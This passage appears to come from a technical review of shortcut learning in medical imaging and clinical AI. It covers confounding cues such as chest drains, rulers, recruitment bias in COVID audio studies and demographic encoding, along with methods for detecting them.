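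The model's errors suggest that the hospital signature in its features also affected its diagnoses. When a classifier built on these features chose the wrong cancer, the mistake could be traced to slides of other cancers from the same hospital. A later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises, found that none was fully robust, although models trained on more data tended to do better. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models, including Virchow2, to reduce the problem.

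### Rulers and ink on the skin

Doctors often place a ruler next to a mole that worries them and may mark the skin with ink before removing the mole. In 2018 Narla and colleagues reported that their skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a growth malignant when the picture included a ruler. Winkler and colleagues (2019) compared images of moles with and without surgical ink. The ink raised a classifier's melanoma scores, so the classifier wrongly classified more harmless moles as cancer.

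Unlike the brand of a scanner, a ruler reflects a doctor's judgement about the individual patient. A classifier that relies on rulers repeats the doctor's suspicion, much like the imaginary classifier that used only a hospital's tag.

### Volunteers who already had symptoms

During the pandemic, many research groups tried to detect COVID-19 from smartphone recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers with promising results by July 2022, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. For their own study, they gathered recordings from 67,842 people with PCR results, 23,514 of them positive, between March 2021 and March 2022 as part of the British government's response to the pandemic.

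The volunteers came from a community infection survey and from the national Test and Trace service. Most people who used the main Test and Trace testing programme did so because they had symptoms, so infected people without symptoms were unlikely to enter the study that way. As a result, 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. The team estimated that about 65% of infected people in the general population would have had symptoms.

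The team's best classifier used recordings of a spoken sentence and had an AUC of 0.846. Its AUC fell to 0.619 on a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched so that both groups had the same mix of ages, genders and symptoms. For recordings of three coughs, the AUC fell from 0.809 to 0.577.

The table compares the speech classifier with a rule that labels everyone with any symptom as infected. The middle column represents a general population in which 20% of uninfected people have symptoms.

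| | Study volunteers | General population (simulated) | Matched volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people with symptoms | 96% | 65% | 93% |
| Uninfected people with symptoms | 27% | 20% | 93% |
| AUC of the symptom rule | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| AUC of the speech classifier | 0.846 | 0.733 | 0.619 |

In the first two groups, the classifier did no better than asking people whether they had symptoms. It had probably learned something close to a rule that people who sound ill have COVID-19, since most ill people in the study did.

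The way people joined the study strengthened that rule. The virus caused some of the symptoms, but the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the volunteers, compared with 0.15 in the illustrative general population. Recruitment can also link infection to a symptom that COVID-19 doesn't cause, if the symptom affects who gets tested.

Other demanding tests failed to reveal the problem. The AUC was 0.800 when the test set included groups absent from the training data, and 0.818 on recordings made after 29 November 2021, later than any in the training set. Both tests used people recruited in the same way, so symptoms still predicted infection well. Once the team matched the volunteers, the AUC fell to about 0.62 on the later recordings too.

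The remaining advantage over guessing might come from the sound of COVID-19 itself, but the team suspected that some of it came from unmeasured differences, such as unreported symptoms or background noise. In one test, they replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. A simpler classifier still had an AUC of 0.55, down from 0.60. Since all the recordings now came from uninfected people, something other than COVID-19 must have helped to separate the groups.

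Relying on a cough is a shortcut here, even though COVID-19 does cause coughing, because the app was meant to find infections that people couldn't identify from their own symptoms. A questionnaire can ask about a cough directly. In the simulated general population, a model that used reported symptoms and basic personal details had an AUC of 0.757, slightly higher than the speech classifier's. Combining the two gave 0.787, so the recordings added a little information. Coppock and colleagues note that audio could still be useful for passive monitoring, or when people have a reason to lie about their symptoms.

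### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined how these drains affected a classifier. Most of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in their data showed a drain, so doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax in those cases.

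The classifier, a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH collection, had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. An overall score can hide this difference. If 60% of the sick patients had drains, and the researchers compared both groups with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be 0.6 × 0.940 + 0.4 × 0.770, or about 0.87. That figure overstates how well the classifier works on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

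The labels add to the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the NIH collection has positive labels on images taken after treatment. In some of those images, the drain may be easier to see than any remaining air.

The difference between 0.940 and 0.770 does not by itself prove that the classifier used the drains, because doctors may leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and a small pneumothorax is harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its classifier gave higher pneumothorax scores to patients with drains whether or not they had a pneumothorax. It had probably learned to treat a drain as a sign of pneumothorax, although patients with drains may differ in other ways that affect the score.

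In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both X-rays and medical text. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called linear probes, at different depths. Each probe predicted pneumothorax from the features at its depth, showing where in the network the information useful for that prediction appeared.

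The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner's. MedCLIP could still be using drains as a shortcut. When every patient in a group has a drain, drains can't help separate the sick from the healthy, so the AUC within that group may look normal even if a drain raises everyone's score.

The researchers therefore also measured confidence, meaning how far a predicted probability was from 0.5. It stayed low in the early parts of the network and rose for the sick patients from the 13th of the 16 blocks. In earlier experiments by Boland and colleagues, red squares added to X-rays affected confidence at a similarly late stage, while noise across the whole image affected it earlier. Pedersen and her co-authors conclude that the late rise is consistent with a shortcut based on a small object such as a drain.

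It is also consistent with the model detecting the disease. Confidence also rose late for sick patients without drains, and the edge of a collapsed lung is a local feature, as a drain is. Among healthy patients, confidence was higher for those with drains, but this measure, the distance from 0.5, doesn't show whether the drain raised or lowered the probability. The drain labels for healthy patients came from another AI model and were unreliable. Three of the five images that the team inspected contained an unlabeled drain. The results justify further tests of MedCLIP, but they are much weaker evidence of a shortcut than the scores in *Slicing Through Bias*.

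### Cues that arrive after the decision

Traces of treatment are harder to recognise as shortcuts than cues from equipment or recruitment. A chest drain is a sign that the patient had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or a similar problem, and it lies where a radiologist would look, whereas a metal token in the corner of an X-ray obviously has nothing to do with pneumonia. An external test may not expose the shortcut, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on common medical practice may do well at new hospitals and still be of little clinical use. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, such a model might miss the cases it was meant to find.

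The drain is a shortcut because a doctor inserts it after making the diagnosis that the model should help with. To notice this, developers need to know when each event happened, and a collection of images and labels often doesn't include that information.

Models can also learn shortcuts from medical records. In a well-known case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a model predicted the risk of death for patients with pneumonia to help hospitals decide whom to admit. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, and in the data they did die less often. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them.

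Suppose that with ordinary care, pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients, and that intensive care lowers the death rate for patients with asthma to 5%. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the records will show death rates of 5% for them and 10% for other patients, and an accurate model will predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. If the hospital then uses the model to send low-risk patients home, the patients with asthma will lose the treatment that made them low-risk, and at least 20% of them may die. Adding more records, even from other hospitals, would not correct the model if those hospitals treat asthma in the same way.

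A model can also pick up on a doctor's suspicion before treatment begins. Badgeley and colleagues cite research by Agniel and colleagues, which found that for 68% of the laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. A blood test ordered at three in the morning, or soon after a previous one, suggests that someone was already worried.

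This is a particular problem for models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American medical records software company, supplies hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and start antibiotics, and both leave traces in the records used to calculate such scores. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues reported that the Epic model was much less accurate when they counted only scores produced before doctors began to test for or treat sepsis.

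Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and doctors recognise 70 of the cases without help and order antibiotics. A score that rose only after an antibiotic order would flag all 70, giving it a respectable sensitivity of 70%. But the doctors would already know about those patients, and the score would miss the other 30, for whom a warning could have changed the treatment.

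## Shortcuts through age, sex and race

A chest X-ray contains information about the patient's age, sex and race. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, a classifier could raise the scores of everyone in that group and miss sick people outside it. To do this, the model must not only encode an attribute such as sex, meaning that researchers can read it from the model's internal features, but also use it, meaning that changing the attribute changes the diagnosis.

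### Encoded but not used

Suppose the last layer of a network receives only two features, *a* and *b*, and adds them to get the log odds of disease. The table gives invented values for four patients.

| Patient | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* | 1.5*a* + 0.5*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sick man | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Healthy woman | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
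| Healthy man | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The network's features encode the patients' sex, because anyone with access to them can compute *a* − *b*, which is 1 for women and −1 for men. But the network doesn't use sex to produce its output, *a* + *b*, which is the same for the sick woman and the sick man, and the same for the two healthy patients.

A network with the same features but different weights in its last layer might calculate 1.5*a* + 0.5*b* instead. It gives each woman a score one point higher than a man in the same state of health, so it uses sex. Sex is equally easy to predict from either network's features, so predicting it successfully can't show which network uses it.

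### Reading race from X-rays

The best-known evidence of encoding concerns race, which radiologists cannot normally tell from chest X-rays or CT scans. In the 2021 preprint *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large American collections of chest X-rays. The AUCs for identifying Black patients were 0.97 to 0.99 on internal tests with the main network design, and 0.96 to 0.98 on tests using a collection the network had not trained on. A network trained on chest CT scans had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources. The Lancet Digital Health published the study in 2022 with Gichoya as first author.

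The researchers treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one, so they looked for physical differences or hospital routines that might explain the result. They tried predicting race from a suspected cue alone and removing the cue from the images.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Cue alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Cue alone | 0.61 |
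| Diagnoses | Cue alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Bone density | Brightest pixels dimmed | 0.94–0.96 |
| A marker or other local detail | One-ninth of the image blacked out | 0.90–0.91 |

None of the cues predicted race well alone, and the networks still predicted it well when the team removed a cue from the images. The networks even recognised race in images filtered to leave only fine texture, though the radiologists on the team could not tell that these images were X-rays.

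These tests rule out each cue as the sole explanation, but Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of cues could still account for the result. Differences in equipment are less likely to be the main cause, because the networks also worked at other hospitals. The team adds that, in two of the collections, patients of all races were X-rayed in the same places using the same procedures.

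### Refried beans and beer

A network can also predict a trait that leaves no mark on the body. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. They published the work in *Scientific Reports* as a warning that shortcut learning can easily produce surprisingly accurate but implausible predictions. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), a paper on misleading language about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and the accompanying saliency maps as spurious.

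Knee bones are unlikely to show whether someone eats beans, but an X-ray can show where and when it was taken. If beans were more popular near one clinic, for example, a network that recognised the clinic could predict diet better than chance. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a press release republished by InDepthNH, lists equipment and clinic markers among the cues such networks use. Healthcare in Europe reports that the algorithm could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

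Hill and his co-authors tried to remove these cues but had only marginal success, because the networks learned others. Their study therefore did not isolate one cue that explained the predictions, but it does show that a high score for predicting a trait is poor evidence that the trait itself is visible.

### Why reading an attribute does not prove use

Banerjee and colleagues also tested a network they had trained to detect disease. They froze its weights, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and to use them in diagnosis.

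In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues showed why the second part of that conclusion does not follow. They repeated the test on the CheXpert collection with several networks, including some that could not have learned to use race in diagnosis.

| Network that supplied the features | AUC for identifying Black patients |
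|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained only on ordinary photographs | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had learned its features without any X-rays, yet they predicted race as accurately as the disease models' features did. General-purpose features retain a lot of information about an image, and the new last layer is trained to extract whatever the researchers choose. Being able to predict race from a model's features therefore doesn't show that its diagnosis depends on race, although a diagnosis couldn't depend on race if the features contained no information about it.

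To check more directly whether a network uses sex and race to predict disease, Glocker and colleagues trained one to predict all three together. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the network's features varied most. Sex varied mainly along the first direction, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, like *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* in the example, so the network could encode all three attributes strongly without using sex or race to predict disease.

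In the model trained only to detect disease, scores for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, differed between Black and White patients (*p* = 0.00025). After the researchers adjusted the test set for age and disease rates, the model still detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients. They found no strong evidence that race caused this difference, but they warn that their visual method could miss weak links.

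### Brown's shortcut test

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) did this for age and pleural effusion, using the NIH chest X-rays.

1. They trained a network to detect effusion, froze its features, and trained a new last layer to predict age. The average error was 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion model therefore encoded some information about age.
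2. They trained new networks with two last layers, one for effusion and one for age, and multiplied the age layer's gradient by a chosen number before it reached the shared features. A positive number strengthened the encoding of age. A negative number reversed the gradient, which pushed the features to contain less information about age.
3. They used 25 multipliers and five random starts for each, which made 125 models. For each model, they measured the encoding again by freezing the features and predicting age.
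4. They measured how much each model's errors depended on age. One logistic regression related age to the chance of a positive result among patients with effusion, and another did so among patients without it. The unfairness score *s* is the average size of the two slopes, so 0 means no steady change with age. A score of 0.02 corresponds to a difference of about 22% per decade, since e^(0.02 × 10) = 1.22. (Strictly, this factor applies to the odds of a positive result.)
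5. They checked whether unfairness rose and fell with the encoding of age across the models, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.

They also removed selected patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. In the table, a negative correlation means that models that predicted age less accurately, and therefore encoded it more weakly, were fairer.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
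|---|---|---|
| Balanced | approximately none | 0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 (*p* = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 (*p* < 0.001) |

As intended, the test found a strong shortcut where the researchers had strengthened the link with age and no clear shortcut where they had removed it. Measuring only how well the models encoded age would have been misleading. Among models that predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the disparity was about 1.6% per decade after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data.

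Brown and colleagues then applied the test to race, in a model that detected an enlarged heart on CheXpert images. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47), and some fairer models were just as accurate as the original.

In a third case, a skin-disease model was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. The model encoded age strongly, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. But changing how strongly it encoded age did not clearly change the unfairness (correlation −0.18, *p* = 0.07). The researchers conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggest that acne might look different in older people or be labelled less reliably.

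That negative result is uncertain because the correlation for acne was almost as large as the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and it fell just short of statistical significance. The test can find evidence of a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

It also depends on an unusual definition. Brown and colleagues call an attribute's effect a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. This allows a model to use age when age really helps. Other definitions of a shortcut disagree on this case.

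### Corrections that fail at another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same relationship on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, to predict three diseases or "no finding" (no sign of disease). They measured fairness by comparing how often the models missed disease in different groups, and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

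Models that encoded an attribute more strongly usually had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. This is consistent with Brown's finding that encoding is a poor guide to fairness, because Brown compared models trained on different data, while Yang's models were all trained on the same collection.

The correlations are weaker evidence than Brown's test that the models use demographic information, because the models were trained with different settings, which could have affected encoding and fairness separately. Some gaps may also reflect who was in the test set. When Glocker and colleagues matched racial groups by age and disease rates, the differences for "no finding" seemed to disappear on CheXpert and shrank considerably on MIMIC-CXR.

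Yang and his co-authors then tried several training methods meant to correct shortcuts. On the Boston images, some methods closed the gaps with little loss of AUC. Standard models had a 20-point gap in missed cases of enlarged heart between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and the corrected models nearly eliminated it.

The corrections did not reliably carry over to images from elsewhere. The team compared fairness in Boston with fairness on other collections for 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. But for effusion and age, the correlation was almost perfect (0.98).

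When a model moves to a new hospital, its error rate can rise more for some groups than for others. A "no finding" model trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On images from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. A developer who checked fairness only at Stanford would have missed this gap.

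Measuring how strongly models encoded patients' attributes was still useful for choosing among them. Across 42 comparisons, the models that encoded the attributes least had smaller fairness gaps on outside data than the models with the smallest gaps on data from the training source. The evidence on race is narrower than that on age and sex because only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race.

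### Tests of foundation models

These questions also matter for foundation models, because developers build many diagnostic tools on the same model's features. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) compared one such model with a network trained on CheXpert and found that the foundation model's features differed more between the sexes and between racial groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists with more than ten years' experience tried to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The features of that study's foundation model contained more of this information than the radiologists could extract from the images.

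Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether such information helped to predict disease. Their main analysis covered six foundation models, 24 patient attributes and ten labels, using 230,697 Boston X-rays. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the features *X* from the attribute, then subtracted its predictions to get cleaned features *X̃*. They trained one simple classifier on each set of features and calculated

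dependence = AUC(*X*) − AUC(*X̃*).

| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the features | Average AUC lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but contributed almost nothing to the AUC. The loss in AUC depended mainly on how closely an attribute was associated with the label. Heart failure is relevant to many labels because it can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up in the chest, so a model that relies on signs of it is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

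A classifier can use an attribute even if removing it barely lowers the AUC. In the example of four patients, the score 1.5*a* + 0.5*b* uses sex but ranks both sick patients above both healthy ones, so its AUC is 1.0. The AUC would still be 1.0 after someone removed sex and retrained the last layer, so the measured dependence would be zero. Yet at a cut-off of 1, the original layer would flag the sick woman and miss the sick man.

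The cleaning was also incomplete. A small neural network could still predict sex from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex classifier might use this information. Kim and colleagues repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method, and removing sex and race still had the smallest effects. However, they kept the foundation models frozen, and developers often retrain such models for a particular task.

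Removing race barely narrowed the average difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to differences in how common the findings were and how they appeared in each group, and partly to chance in the smaller groups. Yang and colleagues think removing such information helps, but they retrained whole networks and measured missed diagnoses instead of AUC.

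### Whether to remove age and sex

Age and sex affect the probability of many diseases. Breast cancer, for instance, is much more common in women, so a model that ignored sex would lose useful information. But a model that uses such information correctly can still miss more disease in low-risk groups.

Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 older patients, of whom 20% have a disease, and 1,000 younger ones, of whom 5% have it. Haze appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, whatever their age. When there is haze, a classifier that uses age puts the probability of disease at 67% for an older patient and 30% for a younger one, while a classifier that ignores age puts it at 53% for both. With a cut-off of 50%, the results are as follows.

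| | With age | Without age |
|---|---|---|
| Older sick patients found | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Younger sick patients found | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 80 | 175 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Using age reduces total errors from 225 to 170, but the classifier then misses every younger patient with the disease. Without age, the classifier finds most of these patients, but it raises 95 more false alarms and gives misleading probabilities for both age groups.

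In this example, changing the cut-off would be better than removing age. At a cut-off of 25%, the classifier that uses age would flag everyone with haze, just like the one that doesn't, and its probabilities would still be correct. A lower cut-off also makes sense if missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm.

Real models show similar trade-offs. In Brown's original effusion data, weakening the encoding of age made the models slightly fairer but less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that the reliability of predicted probabilities differed more between age groups in fairer "no finding" models. When Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) together, the AUC fell by 0.026, and the gaps by sex or age did not systematically shrink.

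These results do not justify letting a model rely on age without limit. A training set may exaggerate the link between age and disease, as Brown's biased data did, or the link may be weaker at the hospital that buys the model. Yang and colleagues argue that where an attribute really affects a disease, a model's reliance on it should match the size of that effect. Developers therefore need to know the effect in the population they serve, which they may not be able to learn from images and labels alone.

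Race is harder to justify as a diagnostic cue. Brown and colleagues regard race as a social construct, so they think any use of it is likely to be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues point out that race can be linked to disease through social and economic conditions, but these links vary between places and over time. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that developers could remove race from images, because the networks they tested stopped recognising it only when the images were too degraded for diagnosis. They favour checking models for unequal results and training them to reduce the differences.

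A model can become fairer without losing accuracy. When Brown and colleagues balanced the ages of patients with and without effusion in the training data, the models became fairer and their average AUC went from 0.882 to 0.883. However, the original age gap was only about three years, so balancing removed little useful information. For a disease that mainly affects older people, it could reduce accuracy much more.

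## How shortcuts are detected

To show that a diagnostic model takes a shortcut, researchers need evidence that the training data contain a cue other than disease, and that the model's diagnoses depend on this cue. Most tests provide only one of these. Maguolo and Nanni's test with blacked-out lungs, for example, showed that the data contained a shortcut, but not that a diagnostic model had used it. Testing a model at a second hospital cannot identify the cue, and it misses any cue that works at both hospitals. Comparing matched patients, as in the hip-fracture and audio studies, shows how well a model performs when known cues are equal, but researchers can match patients only on cues that somebody recorded. For models that read text as well as images, researchers can also withhold the image and check whether the score drops.

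### Shortcut detectives

Some cues affect the whole image, so researchers can't cover them up. Contrast (the difference between light and dark areas) and sharpness (how crisp the edges are) depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software, so they vary between hospitals. Disease also changes the contrast and fine detail of the lungs, which makes these cues hard to separate from real signs. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues built networks that respond to only one of these cues and used them to check datasets before anyone trained a diagnostic model.

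1. They took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings from a Boston hospital and divided them at random into two equal groups.
2. They changed the sharpness of every image in one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Neither group showed disease, so the network had to learn the difference in sharpness. They trained other networks in the same way for contrast, using five network designs for each cue.
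3. They tested these "shortcut detectives" on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same eight months. A detective should have an AUC near 0.5 here, because a higher score could mean that it was responding to disease. The contrast detectives scored 0.47 to 0.49 and the sharpness detectives 0.49 to 0.56.
4. They then changed the sharpness or contrast of only the infected patients' images in the Henry Ford data. The matching detectives scored 1.00. When the researchers changed the uninfected patients' images instead, the AUC was 0.00, which is also perfect separation, but in the reverse order.

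The team certified the detectives that passed both exams and ran them on four other COVID-19 datasets. The table gives the AUCs for the DenseNet-based detectives.

| Dataset | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Valencia region, Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (many institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

COVIDx, here in a later and larger version than the one used for COVID-Net, clearly offered a shortcut. A network never trained on COVID-19 labels could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx fairly well by image sharpness alone. The Valencia data did much better than in DeGrave's audit, probably because Zhang's uninfected patients came from the same collection as the infected ones.

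A high AUC shows that a dataset's classes differ in sharpness or contrast, but not that a particular model has used the difference. Disease could also contribute to the AUC if the infected patients in COVIDx had more visible changes than those at Henry Ford. An AUC near 0.5 rules out only the cue tested, since a contrast test would not reveal a difference in markers or patients' ages. What counts as "near" is a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues treat the Valencia data as free of both shortcuts, although the contrast score of 0.56 was reliably above 0.5 and a classifier could have gained a little from the difference.

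### How much a chest X-ray reveals about COVID-19

The team also trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, which contained a similar number of images.

| Test images | AUC, trained on COVIDx | AUC, trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Wisconsin | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Valencia | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC | 0.57 | 0.75 |

On images from elsewhere, the COVIDx model lost about 80% of its advantage over guessing, while the Henry Ford model lost almost none.

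A perfect AUC should have been a warning. In Milan, 21% of infected patients had no visible changes on their first X-ray. Suppose a classifier ranked every infected patient with visible changes above every uninfected patient, but could only guess about the other infected patients. Its AUC would be 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.90. In practice it would probably be lower, because other illnesses can look like COVID-19. A network may detect changes that radiologists miss, and sicker patients are easier to diagnose, but neither seems likely to explain a score of 1.00.

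The Henry Ford model's AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 are close to what human readers achieve. If a reader only calls each image positive or negative, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. That average is 0.80 for the experienced radiologist in Milan and about 0.73 for the studies that Cochrane pooled.

The real signal in an ordinary mix of patients therefore seems moderate. That figure isn't a fixed limit, since DeepCOVID-XR scored 0.88 on its own test images. The figure may also reflect some shortcuts that work at all four sources, such as the direction of the X-ray beam.

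### What saliency maps miss

Saliency maps can reveal cues that nobody thought to build a detector for, as Expected Gradients did with the laterality markers in the COVID-19 audit. But a map only shows where a model's evidence is. It doesn't identify the evidence, and it can't pinpoint a cue that covers the whole image, such as contrast.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested saliency maps on models whose shortcuts they had planted. One task was to estimate the stage of bone development from X-rays of children's hands. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of one class, children before puberty, so that the tag predicted the class. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead. They also ran the experiments on knee X-rays and pictures of dogs.

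To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, they called the model "spurious". They called a model "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three cues.

They then measured how similar the resulting saliency maps were, using a score on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, using four methods of making the maps.

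| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without a tag | 0.35–0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also partly highlighted it when the model ignored it, so a bright patch over a marker can be a false alarm. The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks at images without one. For one method, the spurious model's maps looked much like the normal model's. For the other three, the similarity was weak, but an engineer would not normally have a clean model for comparison, and the maps could not reveal the tag because the images didn't contain it. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when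 the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and his co-authors also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who saw only the predictions of a model that relied on a shortcut gave it a median of 4. Those who saw saliency maps gave it 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw results from a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how much a named concept, such as "hospital tag", affects the output, so someone has to name the right concept before it can reveal a shortcut.

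Some saliency maps also barely depend on the model. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, which suggests that the maps partly trace edges in the image. DeGrave's team had checked for this kind of problem by replacing the highlighted pixels.

Researchers have not settled how widely explanation methods fail to detect unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on this task and argues that some may be effective.

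### Comparing maps across a dataset

One person can inspect only so many maps, and a cue such as a patient's sex may not be visible to people at all. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a method called OSCAR that turns saliency maps into statistics for a whole dataset. It compares three models:

- the test model, which developers want to check
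- a baseline model, trained for the same diagnosis on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced
- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself, such as sex.

The program makes a saliency map of every test image for each model and divides the maps into small blocks. It ranks the blocks within each map from most to least important, then takes each block's median rank across all the images. This produces one list per model, showing which parts of an image the model generally relies on.

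If the test model takes a shortcut through sex, its list should resemble the attribute model's list. Some resemblance is innocent, because both models may rely on the middle of the chest more than the corners. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes whatever the baseline model's list can explain:

*ρ* = (*r*_TA − *r*_TB × *r*_AB) / √[(1 − *r*_TB²)(1 − *r*_AB²)].

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between two lists, and T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and baseline models. Suppose the test and attribute lists each have a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline list. If the correlation between the two is 0.49, the partial correlation is 0, because the baseline explains all of the resemblance. If it is 0.90, the partial correlation is (0.90 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.80.

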